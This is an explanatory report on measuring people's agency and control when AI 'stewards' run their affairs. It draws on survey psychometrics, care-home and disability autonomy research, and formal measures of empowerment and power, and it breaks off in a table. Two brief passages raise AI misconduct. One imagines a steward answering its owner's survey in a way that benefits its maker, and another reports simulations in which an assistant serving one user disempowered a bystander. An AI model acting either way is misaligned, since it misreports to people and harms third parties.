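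They tested the versions with two common measures of fit, which show how well a proposed grouping reproduces the pattern of answers. RMSEA measures error, and they counted 0.05 or less as good. CFI measures improvement over a model that treats the questions as unrelated, and they counted 0.90 as acceptable and 0.95 as good. The figures below are for their best type of model, which has one general factor alongside narrower ones.

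| Version | RMSEA, 2004–06 / 2013–14 | CFI, 2004–06 / 2013–14 |
|---|---|---|
| **Indicators, 13 questions** | 0.036 / 0.042 | 0.911 / 0.874 |
| **Indicators, 11 questions** | 0.036 / 0.047 | 0.942 / 0.893 |
| **Indicators, 9 questions** | 0.030 / 0.035 | 0.973 / 0.966 |
| **Personal Agency Scale, 9 questions** | 0.041 / 0.036 | 0.951 / 0.962 |

The nine-question versions fit best, but good fit only means that the answers group together as the model predicts. Whether the groups measure agency depends on the questions. Two of the coping questions are close to questions about welfare. One is whether "the demands of everyday life often get me down", and the other is whether the respondent feels overwhelmed by her responsibilities. The Personal Agency Scale also correlated at about 0.5 with life satisfaction and nearly 0.7 with self-esteem. The two direct questions about how much control people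 had over their lives were dropped in the first two rounds.

Automation could therefore raise a person's agency score while reducing her control. Suppose a woman answers on a scale from 1 to 7, with higher numbers meaning more agency. After she gets a steward, her answers to the three coping questions each rise from 3 to 6, because the steward now pays her bills. Her answers to the three control questions each fall from 5 to 3, and her answers about achieving goals stay the same. The coping answers add 9 points to her total and the control answers subtract 6, so the survey team records a 3-point gain in agency. Reporting the three groups of questions separately would reveal the loss of control.

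The indicators also leave out people's ability to get things done through others and to act as a group, because MIDUS had no suitable questions. The researchers call the result "a conspicuously incomplete attempt" at a full index. The omission matters a lot where people do nearly everything through a steward. The researchers have tested the indicators only on Americans aged 35 or older.

### Value judgements in the scoring

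A researcher has to decide what counts as more agency before scoring answers. Gram, Morrison and Skordis-Worrall (2018), in *Organising Concepts of 'Women's Empowerment' for Measurement*, argue that most measures of empowerment contain value judgements as well as factual ones. They imagine a newly married couple in Nepal who want a child. The wife would like to finish university and get a job, but worries about having enough time for the child. Her husband suggests she give up her studies and stay at home. One researcher could score this as disempowering, because she would depend on his income, and another as empowering, because he is relieving her of the double burden of a job and childcare.

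Gram and colleagues identify five choices behind such disagreements. Researchers have to decide whether to measure individuals or groups, whether the obstacles that matter are in people's minds or in their circumstances, and whether people should define their own goals or experts should define them. They also have to decide whether help from others counts as power or dependence, and whether to measure people's future options or the motives behind their past choices. The Relative Autonomy Index measures motives, while "could you decide if you wished?" measures options, which may partly explain why the two agree so little in Bangladesh.

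A policy that reserves 1% of civil service jobs for local women shows how much the first choice can matter. Each woman gains a chance at a job, but women as a group gain very little. The town's one staffed bank counter is a similar case. All 1,000 residents could truthfully say that they could go back to using it, but adding up their answers would greatly exaggerate the town's ability to do without stewards.

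Gram and colleagues say that averaging doesn't resolve these disagreements, because the arguments for one measure are often arguments against the other. They advise researchers to state their assumptions, choose one main measure and use the others to check how far the result depends on that choice. Their argument is a strong objection to a single index of empowerment but a weaker one to a set of separate scores, since a reader who thinks that help from a steward is a form of dependence can look only at direct control. The survey team still has to choose which scores to collect.

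### Options people never saw

A resident can report only the options she knows about. Suppose the clinic has 12 doctors but her steward always shows her the same three. She picks one, gets on well with him and tells the interviewer she can choose her doctor freely. Her situation differs from an adaptive preference, because she might want one of the other nine as soon as she heard of them.

Survey researchers faced this problem long before AI. Gram and colleagues describe an ethnography of a South Indian fishing village in which women often regarded domestic violence as a force of nature, which made it hard for them to imagine life without it. Asking those women whether they had enough choice would have revealed little about how much control they had.

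One check is to get a list of options from a source other than the steward. The survey team could ask the clinic for the names of its 12 doctors, show residents the list and ask which doctors they knew they could see. If residents pick three on average, they know of a quarter of their options.

The team could also test whether this ignorance affects how people rate their own control. Before asking for the rating, it would show a random half of the residents the full list and the other half an equally long list of things they already know. If the first group averages 6 out of 10 and the second averages 8, the second group's rating depends partly on not knowing what is on the full list.

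### Different ways of using a scale

Two people with equal control may give different answers because they use the scale differently. In their study of Chad, Vaz and colleagues warned that answers to the ladder question may reflect optimism, outgoingness or low aspirations, and that people may mean different things by the same step. A one-point gap between two countries could come entirely from these differences in how people answer.

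The Relative Autonomy Index is partly protected against this. Its three weights add up to zero, so someone who agrees with everything and answers 4, 4 and 4 scores 0, as does someone who answers 1, 1 and 1. The index is not protected against people's tendency to avoid the ends of a scale. Tomas answered 1, 1 and 4 and scored +9. A more cautious man with the same reasons might answer 2, 2 and 3 and score only +3.

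A better check is to have everyone rate the same imaginary person. IFPRI's survey tool *Motivational autonomy and internalized norms* already uses short stories to ask about people's motives. For the town, a story might describe Rosa, who can change any order her steward places but can't dismiss the steward. Suppose a man in one country rates both Rosa's control and his own at 8, while a woman in another rates Rosa's at 5 and her own at 6. His rating of himself is two points higher than hers, but only she thinks she has more control than Rosa. The comparison is fair only if both understood the story the same way and judged themselves by the standard they applied to Rosa.

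Differences can also arise within one country. The Bangladesh researchers tested whether their questions worked identically for men and women, and found that they did not. Before comparing the scores of people who grew up with stewards and people who didn't, a survey team should run the same test on those two groups.

### When the assistant fills in the form

A resident who lets her steward handle all her paperwork may let it answer the survey too. The survey team would then receive a machine's prediction of how she feels, and the machine's maker might benefit from a high score. Even if she answers for herself, she may ask the steward what a question means, or hesitate to criticise it while it is listening.

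Tinonin faced a similar difficulty with powerful relatives. A female interviewer questioned the young mother alone in one part of the house while the mother-in-law and other members of the household answered general questions in another. The survey team could likewise question residents away from the steward. It might interview 200 randomly chosen residents at home, with every device out of the room, and let the other 800 answer online. If the average is 8.4 online and 7.1 at home, the team needs to explain the difference before publishing the online figure.

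The gap wouldn't prove that stewards had filled in the forms, because people also answer differently when a stranger sits opposite them. Giving half of the 200 a paper form to complete alone in the same room would help separate the two effects.

Tinonin's interviewers also asked each woman to go through the previous 24 hours, and added "no control" as a possible reason for acting, for people whose circumstances left them no choice. An interviewer in the town could ask a resident what she ate yesterday, who picked it and when she last changed an order. If she can't remember what she had for dinner, but the answer on her online form is that she plans all her own meals, the interviewer has good reason to doubt that she filled it in herself.

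## What old-age care and disability services have learned about measuring control

Care homes and disability services look after many people who decide little about their own day. Staff cook the meals, keep the medicines and set the timetable, so researchers there have already had to distinguish control from comfort. The English government runs a yearly survey of adults who get long-term care through their local council. In 2024–25, 93.2% of them had at least adequate food and drink and 94.2% felt at least adequately safe, but only 77.3% had at least adequate control over their daily lives, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Measures from ASCOF, England*.

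### Deciding and doing

In *Autonomy in Long Term Care* (1988), the ethicist Bart Collopy distinguished decisional autonomy (making decisions) from executional autonomy (carrying them out). He warned against treating people who can no longer carry out their decisions as if they could no longer make them. A woman whose arthritis stops her from buttoning a blouse can still choose the blue one and have an aide button it. Her neighbour may dress himself without help, but have to do it at six because the night shift ends at seven.

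He also distinguished direct autonomy from delegated autonomy, in which people choose to leave a matter to somebody else. *Older people's perceived autonomy in residential care* (Moilanen, Kangasniemi and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 46 studies. In one of them, a German survey of 560 nursing home residents, residents chose when to take part in decisions and when to leave them to others. A resident quoted in *A Quantitative Meta-Analysis and Qualitative Meta-Synthesis of Aged Care Residents' Experiences* (Bradshaw, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) said they could no longer manage alone and "didn't want to."

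Other residents do mind no longer doing things themselves. Bradshaw and colleagues also quote one who wanted to "make my bed myself". If an aide makes the bed exactly as this resident asks, she keeps her decisional autonomy but still loses something she cared about.

To count as control, a decision also has to have some effect. Suppose a resident asks for a bath at eight in the evening and gets one at three in the afternoon. A researcher who notes only that staff asked her would record that she had a choice, even though her answer changed nothing.

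### Autonomy scales for care homes

Most autonomy scales for care homes measure how much autonomy residents feel they have. Andresen and Puggaard (2008), in *Autonomy among physically frail older people in nursing home settings*, chose a short one for a trial in nine Danish homes. A tester reads out six statements, the resident answers each on a five-point scale, and the mean score counts as low, average or high autonomy.

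All 50 participants needed help with at least one basic task, such as eating, dressing or going to the toilet. Those in one group named the daily activities they most wanted to improve, keep up or take up again, and staff built a 12-week programme around those activities. The others received their usual care. Moilanen and colleagues summarise the result as showing that individual support can enable autonomy. Because the scale measures self-determination, a resident's score could rise even if she needed as much help getting dressed as before.

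The Hertz Perceived Enactment of Autonomy Scale is longer, with 31 statements about acting voluntarily, as an individual and under one's own direction. In *Everyday Matters in the Lives of Nursing Home Residents* (1997), Rosalie Kane and colleagues instead asked about specific matters, such as bedtime, food, roommates and telephone use. They recorded how much residents cared about having a choice and how much choice residents felt they had.

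Pairing ratings of control with ratings of importance would be useful in the town. Suppose a man rates his control over both his meals and his savings at 2 out of 10, but rates the importance of controlling his meals at 1 and his savings at 9. He may be happy to delegate his meals, while his low control over his savings is a grievance. The survey team should publish his control ratings for both, because what he cares about may change.

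Some of these scales may partly measure physical ability, which would be a weakness in a survey of automation. In a Belgian survey of 391 residents that Moilanen and colleagues review, people who could manage daily tasks alone scored higher on autonomy than people who couldn't. This may be because staff take decisions away from frail residents, but the questions may also give higher scores to people who do things unaided.

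The other weakness is that researchers often leave out people who have trouble answering. The Danish trial excluded anyone who scored below 16 out of 30 on a common test of mental function. Andresen and Puggaard cite a study of 11 Danish homes in which more than half the residents had reduced cognitive function.

Recording where people live is a poor substitute for asking them how much control they have. The English government uses the share of care users who live at home or with family as an indicator of independence. But Moilanen and colleagues review research from Ireland and the United Kingdom in which older people in institutions reported more opportunity to make their own decisions than people who received care at home.

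### England's question about daily life

The Adult Social Care Outcomes Toolkit (ASCOT) is a set of questionnaires for judging what care services achieve. *Quality of life in a broader perspective* (van Loon, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2017) describes a version that covers eight areas of life, with four possible answers for each. One area is control over daily life, and the English survey uses the same question about it.

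| Answer | Share of care users in England, 2024–25 |
|---|---|
| As much control over daily life as I want | 34.4% |
| Adequate control | 42.9% |
| Some control, but not enough | 17.7% |
| No control | 5.0% |

Van Loon and colleagues link the words "as I want" in the top answer to Sen's idea of capability. The wording is fair to people who delegate, because a woman who gladly leaves her meals to the cook can still give the top answer. But someone who has stopped wanting control can also give that answer, which makes the wording less useful for detecting a loss of agency. The toolkit's designers partly address such adaptive preferences by weighting the answers by the general public's preferences. However, this changes only how much each answer counts, and a person who has stopped wanting control would still give the same answer.

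The Department of Health and Social Care publishes the share of people with at least adequate control, 77.3%, as a separate indicator. It also publishes a quality-of-life score, which averaged 19.0 out of 24. This score is the sum of answers in eight areas, including control, each worth 0 to 3 points. Based on the shares in the table, control contributes about 2.1 points on average, which leaves about 16.9 out of 21 for the other seven areas.

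The combined score would also hide a large loss of control. If everyone who now has as much control as they want lost all of it, and no other answer changed, the average would fall only from 19.0 to 17.9. A reader might mistake that for a modest decline in comfort.

The survey also asks respondents to rate their quality of life as a whole, which is a better measure to compare with control. In 2024–25, 62.0% called it good or better, 27.6% "alright" and 10.3% bad or worse, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Personal social services ASCS report, England*. Even if everyone who rated their life bad or worse also lacked enough control, they would make up only 10.3 percentage points of the 22.7% who lacked it. At least 12.4% of care users, about one in eight, therefore lacked enough control while rating their lives "alright" or better. The department releases the individual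 answers, so an analyst could calculate the exact share.

All these figures come from the 24% of sampled people who returned the questionnaire (60,495 of 248,010). The department weights the answers to match the population that uses care, but weighting can't correct for the fact that people with little control are less able to return a form. The figures don't include the 2025–26 results, which the department published on 29 October 2026 in its *Adult social care survey report, England* (2026).

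### Experiments that gave residents more control

Surveys show how much control people report, but not what happens when they gain some. Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin tested this in a Connecticut nursing home and reported the results in *The Effects of Choice and Enhanced Personal Responsibility for the Aged* (1976). They gave the 47 residents of one floor more responsibility and compared them with the 44 residents of another.

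On one floor, the nursing home's administrator told residents about the decisions they could make for themselves. They could choose a plant to look after and pick which of two nights to see a film. On the other floor, the administrator stressed the staff's responsibility for keeping residents happy. Those residents also got a plant and a film, but nurses watered the plant and staff assigned the night. The two floors therefore had nearly the same comforts. Three weeks later, ratings by nurses who did not know the study's purpose showed overall improvement in 93% of the first group and 21% of the second.

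*Long-Term Effects of a Control-Relevant Intervention with the Institutionalized Aged* (1977), Rodin and Langer's follow-up after 18 months, reported that 7 of the 47 residents given more responsibility had died (15%), compared with 13 of the 44 others (30%). Rodin and Langer first presented this difference as clearly significant, but they had miscalculated the test. In 1978 the journal printed a correction saying the result was only marginally significant. If both groups had faced the same risk of death, chance would produce a gap this large about 9 times in 100.

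Even that figure overstates the evidence, because it treats the residents as 91 independent cases. The researchers assigned treatments to whole floors, and there were only two. A kinder nurse or an infection on one floor could have affected everyone there. The treatment also combined a talk, real choices and daily care of a plant, so the experiment can't show whether making choices or caring for the plant made the difference.

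Richard Schulz ran a tighter comparison in *Effects of Control and Predictability on the Physical and Psychological Well-Being of the Institutionalized Aged* (1976). He randomly assigned about 40 residents of a retirement home to four groups, and students visited three of the groups over two months. One group decided how often the visitors came and how long they stayed. Another was told the times in advance but had no say in them. A third received unannounced visits, and the fourth received none.

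The residents who controlled the visits did better on measures of health and psychological well-being than those with unannounced visits or none. But the residents who only knew the times in advance did about as well. Schulz concluded that the benefit came largely from predictability. A steward in the town could similarly improve its owner's welfare, without increasing her agency, by telling her each morning what it was going to do.

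The visits stopped when the study ended. Schulz and Barbara Hanusa followed the residents for up to 42 months and reported in 1978 that the two groups that had benefited then declined sharply, while the other two stayed fairly stable. Losing a benefit may have been harder on people than never having had it. The decline is weak evidence about losing control as such, because it also affected residents who had known the times of the visits but had not chosen them. A researcher who had stopped measuring after two months would have missed the harm.

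### Why the pooled studies cannot show cause

Bradshaw and colleagues combined later research, from 1994 to 2022. In 18 studies of people in residential care, residents' experience of autonomy had a correlation of 0.33 with their wellness (95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.39). In a simple linear model, autonomy would account for about 11% of the variation in wellness. The experience of being controlled, measured in eight studies, was negatively but more weakly correlated with wellness (−0.16).

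Bradshaw and colleagues sometimes write that autonomy "helped" residents, but they also acknowledge that correlations can't establish this. Wellness could produce autonomy, since a healthy, cheerful resident may find it easier to argue with staff and get her way. A well-run home may offer both better food and more choice. Residents' moods could also affect their answers to both sets of questions. They found no long-term studies that could help establish which came first, but they did find two randomised trials of autonomy-supporting programmes. One programme reduced anxiety and the other increased physical activity, but the trials were too few and too different to pool.

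Some autonomy measures also make it hard to separate agency from welfare. Six of the 18 studies measured autonomy partly by whether people's "basic psychological needs" were satisfied. In self-determination theory, these needs include feeling free to choose, feeling capable and feeling close to others. A resident who makes a good friend could therefore get a higher autonomy score.

The wellness outcomes, in turn, include some agency. Five studies counted "autonomous reliance", or willingly depending on staff, as an outcome, and it had the highest correlation with autonomy, at 0.39. Someone who relies on staff willingly has already exercised some agency. The overlap doesn't explain the whole result, because autonomy's correlation with psychological well-being alone was 0.33. But the result doesn't show how strongly measures of agency and welfare would correlate if they didn't overlap.

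### Independence as control

Disabled activists objected to a different confusion, between independence and doing things without help. The independent-living movement, which developed in Berkeley, California, in the 1960s and 1970s, holds that people are independent when they control the help they get. A standard example compares two people who can't easily dress themselves. One spends two hours dressing alone and is then too tired to go out. The other dresses in fifteen minutes with an assistant she hired and goes to work. The first person would score higher on a rehabilitation scale that awards points for unaided dressing, but the movement would call the second more independent.

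The United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006) turned much of this into law. Article 19 gives disabled people the same opportunity as others to choose where and with whom they live. Article 12 recognises their equal legal capacity and requires states to give them the support they need to exercise it.

The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities said in 2014 that supported decision-making should replace guardians deciding for people. Suppose a woman with an intellectual disability needs a flat. A guardian would pick one in her best interests and sign the lease. A supporter would take her to see several, explain the rent with pictures and help her tell the landlord which one she wants. In the committee's view, she must also be able to refuse, change or end the support.

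Some people can't make their wishes understood, even with a great deal of help. For them, the committee asks for the best interpretation of the person's will and preferences, based on what is known about her, rather than a judgement of her best interests. A decision made this way may still follow her values, but the interpretation could be wrong, so a researcher should record it separately from decisions she expressed herself.

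Self-determination scales don't always follow the independent-living view. The Arc's Self-Determination Scale, which Michael Wehmeyer and Kathy Kelchner published in 1995 for adolescents with disabilities, has 72 questions on autonomy, self-regulation, psychological empowerment and self-knowledge. In the autonomy section, respondents say how often they do things such as making their own meals or caring for their own clothes when they have the chance. A young man who plans every dinner and directs an assistant to cook it could get a low score for meals.

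The phrase "when they have the chance" causes another problem. A girl whose care home locks the kitchen might truthfully answer that she cooks every time she has the chance, which is twice a year. Her score would reflect her willingness to act but not the locked kitchen. The newer Self-Determination Inventory, by Karrie Shogren, Wehmeyer and colleagues, puts less weight on chores and covers making choices, pursuing goals and believing that one's actions matter. Researchers using it still need to record people's opportunities separately.

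The Impact on Participation and Autonomy questionnaire accounts for help better. Mieke Cardol and colleagues developed it in the Netherlands around 2000 for adults with chronic conditions. Respondents rate their chances of doing things like washing, getting around the house, spending money and seeing friends how and when they want, and getting help counts as a way of doing them. A man who directs his cook can therefore give a high rating, while someone whose assistant never turns up gives a low one.

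Separate questions ask how much of a problem restrictions in each area are for the respondent. A survey team could use them to distinguish a resident who can't go out when she likes and resents it from one who can't and doesn't mind. Answers about whether a resident can go out bear on agency, and answers about whether she minds are closer to welfare.

### Large choices and small ones

National Core Indicators is an American programme that helps states survey the people who use their disability services. Its 2024–25 survey covered about 30,000 adults with intellectual and developmental disabilities. The figures below come from its *Choice and Decision-Making* (2026).

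| | Institutions | Group homes | Own home | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chose or had some input in where they live** | 31% | 48% | 78% | 57% |
| **Chose or had some input in their housemates, or chose to live alone** | 19% | 29% | 78% | 44% |
| **Decide their daily schedule, alone or with help** | 71% | 86% | 96% | 86% |
| **Have enough choice about free time** | 95% | 93% | 94% | 93% |

The first two rows leave out people who live in the family home, and the last column also includes people in foster or shared homes. The differences between settings disappear in the last row. People in institutions were much less likely to have had a say in their home, their housemates or even their daily schedule, yet 95% said they had enough choice about their free time.

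States show a similar pattern. The share of people with a say in where they live ranged from 28% in South Carolina to 90% in Kentucky, while the share with enough choice about free time ranged only from 86% to 98%. In Texas the two figures were 36% and 92%. A government that published only the free-time figure would miss the large differences between states in how many people have a say in where they live.

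These answers could all be sincere. A person may decide how she spends her evenings but have no say in where she lives. She may also have little experience of other ways to spend an evening. The programme measures the two kinds of choice on separate scales, one for life decisions (home, work, day activities, staff and housemates) and one for everyday choices (schedule, spending money and free time). Residents of the town could score very highly on the everyday scale, because a steward will rearrange dinner for them, and still have no say in who supplies the steward.

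"Some input" is a low bar. Someone who viewed six flats and picked one counts the same as someone whose brother asked whether she liked the room he had already booked. The question about staff is even broader, because it counts people who chose their staff together with people who only knew they could ask for a change. Knowing this matters, but being able to ask for a change gives a person much less control than making the decision.

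The same survey also measured whether staff followed people's wishes separately from whether people were in charge. National Core Indicators' *Data At-A-Glance* (2026) reports that 86% of people said staff did things the way they wanted, but only 19% used self-directed supports, which give people more authority over the services or staff they use. In the programme's separate survey of older people and people with physical disabilities, 62% used self-directed supports and 84% could choose or change the people paid to help them, according to National Core Indicators' *Data At-A-Glance* (2026). People who need help can therefore differ in how much they control it.

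The programme also adjusts its life-decisions scale for age, level of disability, health and other characteristics before comparing states, so that a state doesn't look worse just because it serves more people with severe disabilities. But the adjustment removes part of the link between severe disability and fewer choices from the comparison, and an independent-living activist might regard that link as the main failure. National Core Indicators publishes the unadjusted results too. The survey team in the town should be wary of adjusting residents' scores for how much they rely on stewards, because that could remove the effect it set out to measure.

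### Asking the person before the proxy

Many people in care find a standard questionnaire difficult, so surveys often let a proxy answer on their behalf. National Core Indicators allows this for its questions about choice, provided that the proxy knows the person well and isn't their case manager. Excluding case managers is sensible because they would be evaluating their own work.

Relatives can have a stake too. A brother who chose his sister's group home may sincerely but wrongly remember consulting her. Moilanen and colleagues review a study from Hong Kong in which relatives' opinions often compromised older people's decisions. Staff are no more reliable, since Andresen and Puggaard note that nurses and residents give different accounts of residents' autonomy. Proxies are probably more reliable about things they can see, such as what time someone goes to bed, than about whether the person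 wanted to go.

A good survey therefore tries several ways to get the person's own answers first. An interviewer can offer simpler wording, pictures, a communication device or a second visit at a better time of day. The English survey has an easy-read version. If these fail, the interviewer can watch how staff respond when the person pushes away something they offer. The survey uses a proxy's answers only as a last resort and labels them so that analysts can separate them.

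The team can check how much proxies' answers differ from people's own by asking both the person and the proxy when the person can answer. Suppose 100 care home residents and their relatives answer separately, and 45 residents but 70 relatives say that the resident chose the home. Replacing missing answers with relatives' answers would then make choice look more common than residents say it is. The team shouldn't correct for this by subtracting 25 points from every proxy figure, because the residents who couldn't answer may have had even less say than those who could.

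In the town, the rule that excludes case managers should exclude stewards as well, since they too provide the service.

### Recording offers and scoring support

Residents' answers about choice are easier to interpret alongside a record of the choices they were offered. An observer in a care home could record, for each of one resident's 21 meals in a week, whether staff offered an alternative, whether she understood the offer and whether she got what she picked. Suppose staff offered an alternative at 12 meals, and she understood the offer at 9 of those and got what she picked at 6 of the 9. She had an effective choice at 6 of 21 meals, or 29%, even if she tells an interviewer that she has enough choice.

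The record should also include larger decisions that come up rarely. A week of observation won't show whether she chose the home, because that decision may date from four years ago. The researcher has to ask how she came to live there, which other places she saw and what would have happened if she had refused. Counting every decision equally would let hundreds of offers of tea or coffee outweigh one decision about where to live.

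Support should count as a means of exercising agency. If a man directs an assistant to cook a curry, the researcher should credit him with the decision and record separately that someone else cooked. He should get this credit only if the curry was his idea, or at least his choice. An assistant who says "you'd like soup today, wouldn't you?" has helped with dinner without supporting a decision. Researchers can ask what would have happened if he had wanted something else, to help distinguish supporting a decision from only helping with the task.

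Counting all help as empowerment would be the opposite mistake to counting only direct control, because agency would appear to rise with every new service, even one that residents couldn't refuse.

### Where the comparison with automation breaks down

Care services are a useful model for the town, but dependence has different causes there. Most people enter care because they already need help, so an assistant restores options that illness or an inaccessible building took away. Many of the town's residents could do their own shopping and banking when the stewards arrived. If they lose those skills, or the shops stop dealing with people, the stewards' help may have created the need for it. A survey team should therefore record what residents could do before they delegated, which a care assessor has less reason to ask.

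The obstacles to control also differ. In many of the studies that Bradshaw and colleagues review, residents blamed staff routines and shortages. One said that some residents had to go to bed at six in the evening. An automated steward can work around the clock, so it could let its owner stay up all night. The owner might then report almost perfect control over bedtimes and meals, yet still be limited by the steward's defaults, the options it left out or its supplier's contract. Care scales contain few questions about these limits.

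Evidence about welfare may not carry over either. Depression is far more common among people in residential care than among older people generally, and some residents in these studies described cruel staff. More control may help residents partly because it lets them escape bad treatment. In a town where the food is good and the steward is patient, losing control might harm people's mood much less. We therefore can't use the correlation of 0.33 to predict how unhappy a loss of agency would make them.

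Finally, people in care live in a wider society that doesn't depend on their carers. An inspector can visit the home, a daughter can complain and a court can overrule a guardian. Surveys of daily life can therefore focus on the individual and leave much of this protection unmeasured. These checks may be less independent in the town, where the inspector's steward might write her report and the daughter's steward might come from the same company as her mother's.

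## Calculating the options open to a person

Residents may not know what options they have, and some will let a steward fill in the questionnaire. Economists and computer scientists have developed measures that don't require anyone to answer questions. A researcher describes what a person could do and what would probably happen as a result, then calculates a score from that description. The score doesn't depend on how content the person is, but it may be too high if the description is wrong.

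### Counting options

The simplest method is to count the options. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proved that anyone who accepts three plausible axioms has to rank sets of options by the number of options they contain. Van Hees (2004), in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options*, explains the axioms. All sets with only one option offer equal freedom, because none of them offers a choice. Two options offer more freedom than either of them alone. And if we add the same new option to two sets, the set that offered more freedom before still does.

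A small example shows how the axioms lead to counting options. Suppose one resident can travel by train or bus and another by car or boat. The train alone and the car alone offer equal freedom, so adding the bus to each makes "train or bus" equal to "car or bus". The bus alone and the boat alone are also equal, so adding the car to each makes "car or bus" equal to "car or boat". The two residents are therefore equally free. Similar steps show that all sets of the same size offer equal freedom and that larger sets always offer more.

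Pattanaik and Xu thought this counting rule naive, and took their theorem as a sign that something was wrong with the axioms. Under the rule, a choice between a train and a red car offers no more freedom than a choice between a blue car and a red car. A steward that offered every cheese in two wrappers would count as doubling its owner's freedom.

### Weighing difference and value

One repair is to account for how much the options differ. Pattanaik and Xu later proposed grouping similar options and counting the groups. Van Hees objects that this ignores degrees of difference, so a blue train and a red bus would offer as much choice as a blue train and a glass of red wine. Other economists have measured freedom of choice by the distance between the two most different options. By that measure, people who may express only far-left and far-right opinions have as much freedom of speech as people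 who may also express everything in between.

Van Hees tried changing the axiom about adding options, so that a new option counts for more the further it is from the nearest one already in the set. This leads to a contradiction with four evenly spaced options, such as holidays of one, two, three and four weeks. A one-week holiday alone offers as much freedom as a four-week holiday alone. Three weeks is further from one than from four, so after adding it, {1, 3} offers more freedom than {3, 4}. Two weeks is equally far from the nearest option in both sets, so after adding that too, {1, 2, 3} offers more freedom than {2, 3, 4}. But if two weeks is added before three, the same reasoning reverses this ranking. Van Hees found similar contradictions with other ways of measuring the distance, though he notes that other theories of diversity avoid them.

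Another repair is to consider how good the options are. *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing* (Foster, 2010) describes the usual method in economics, which values a set of options by the best one. In Foster's example, Jill is a graduate whose favourite career is civil engineering, and she gets the same score whether engineering is her only option or one of fifty. The method is a poor measure of agency because it measures how well things could turn out for Jill and ignores how much choice she has.

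Foster's alternative, "effective freedom", allows for Jill changing her mind. One set offers at least as much freedom as another if its best option is at least as good as the other's under every preference she might come to have. If she might prefer teaching, adding it to engineering increases her freedom, while adding a job she would never want does not. But some sets can't be ranked. If Jill might prefer either career, neither "engineering only" nor "teaching only" offers more freedom than the other. The researcher also has to decide which preferences are possible. Foster shows that if every preference is possible and equally likely, one way of extending the ranking to all sets amounts to simply counting the options.

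### Empowerment in bits

A resident often can't be sure what her actions will lead to. In 2005 the computer scientists Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure called empowerment, for how much an agent's actions can determine what it later perceives. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, define it as the largest possible mutual information between actions and later perceptions. Mutual information is how much knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about the perceptions. Because empowerment is the largest value over all ways of choosing actions, it measures what the agent could do, regardless of what it usually does.

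Empowerment is measured in bits, and one bit is full control over a single yes-or-no outcome. Suppose a resident's heating panel has four buttons that each reliably set a different temperature. Her empowerment over the heating is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If two of the buttons set the same temperature, it is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, and if the buttons have no effect, it is 0. If a two-button panel sets the other button's temperature one time in ten, she has 0.53 bits instead of 1.

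Klyubin and colleagues first tested the measure in a maze of 10 by 10 squares, where an agent could step in four directions or stay put. Nothing was random, so empowerment was the logarithm of the number of squares the agent could reach. With five moves, it ranged from 3.46 bits (11 squares) to 5.52 bits (46 squares), depending on where the agent started.

The result depends on how far ahead the researcher looks. Over one move, an agent in a locked room can have the same empowerment as one in an open field. Over 100 moves, an agent in the maze could reach every square from anywhere, so its starting position would make no difference. In the town, a calculation covering one week would miss almost everything about pensions.

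Empowerment also depends on what the agent can perceive. In another test, an agent could push a box around an open grid. Being near the box raised its empowerment only if it could sense where the box was. Similarly, a resident's empowerment could rise if her bank started sending her statements, even if she gained no new powers over the account. This seems right, because control is hard to use when you can't see its effects.

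The main weakness of empowerment is that it ignores what people want. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives the example of a person with four possible goals and three turns. One robot blocks all four goals but lets her flip one of seven switches, or none, each turn. These eight choices per turn give 9 bits if we count every distinguishable sequence of events. Another robot freezes the switches and lets her attain whichever goal she likes, but this gives only 3.70 bits, so a robot designed to maximise her empowerment would give her the useless switches instead.

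### Heitzig and Potham's measure of power

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, instead base their measure on goals, drawing on Sen's idea of capability. A goal is any state of the world that a person might want, so goals can include famine relief as well as dinner. Heitzig and Potham designed the measure for AI systems to pursue, but a researcher could also use it to assess a town.

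The calculation begins with C, the chance that a person would attain a goal if she pursued it. C is 1 if the goal is already fulfilled and 0 if it is out of reach. Otherwise, it is the average of C over the situations that might come next, multiplied by a discount factor slightly below 1. If the factor is 0.99, a goal that she is certain to attain in two steps has a C of about 0.98. The chances of each next situation come from a model of how she, other people and the AI behave. A goal counts as attained no matter who does the work, so C measures effective power.

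Her individual power, I, combines the chances for all the goals on the list:

I = log₂ (C₁² + C₂² + C₃² + …)

Heitzig and Potham derive this form from axioms. An unreachable goal should add nothing, for example, and delaying every goal equally shouldn't change which of two situations gives her more power. Power over unconnected matters should add up, which is why the formula uses a logarithm. If she can choose freely among four dinners and four room temperatures, she has 16 combinations, and log₂ 16 is 4 bits, 2 from each choice.

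Under another axiom, reliable control is worth more than a spread of uncertain chances. This requires an exponent above 1 but doesn't determine its exact value. Heitzig and Potham suggest 2 because it makes the scores for full control and no control symmetric around zero. Someone who can choose freely among k outcomes scores log₂ k bits. With an exponent of 2, someone who faces k equally likely outcomes whatever she does scores −log₂ k bits.

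| Goals on the list | Chance of attaining each | Sum of squared chances | Individual power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 bits |
| 4 | ½ | 1 | 0 bits |
| 8 | ½ | 2 | 1 bit |

These examples leave out discounting and a requirement that every situation already fulfils at least one goal, which keeps individual power from falling below zero. Someone with a score of 0 can still have options. The person in the second row has the same score as someone who is certain to attain one goal and can't attain any other.

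### Adding people together

Increasing one person's power can reduce another's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* tests this in simulated grids containing a user, an assistant and a bystander. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues report its finding that an assistant maximising the user's empowerment reduced the bystander's in 27–56% of the grids. An assessment of a whole town therefore has to measure everyone's empowerment.

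Heitzig and Potham combine individual scores into an aggregate, P:

P = −log₂ (2^(−ξI₁) + 2^(−ξI₂) + …)

ξ (the Greek letter xi) sets how much priority goes to people with little power, and can be any number above 0. The table compares a pair of residents who have 2 bits each with a pair in which one has 4 bits and the other has 0.

| Individual power | P if ξ = 0.5 | P if ξ = 1 | P if ξ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
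| 2 bits and 2 bits | 0 | 1 | 3 |
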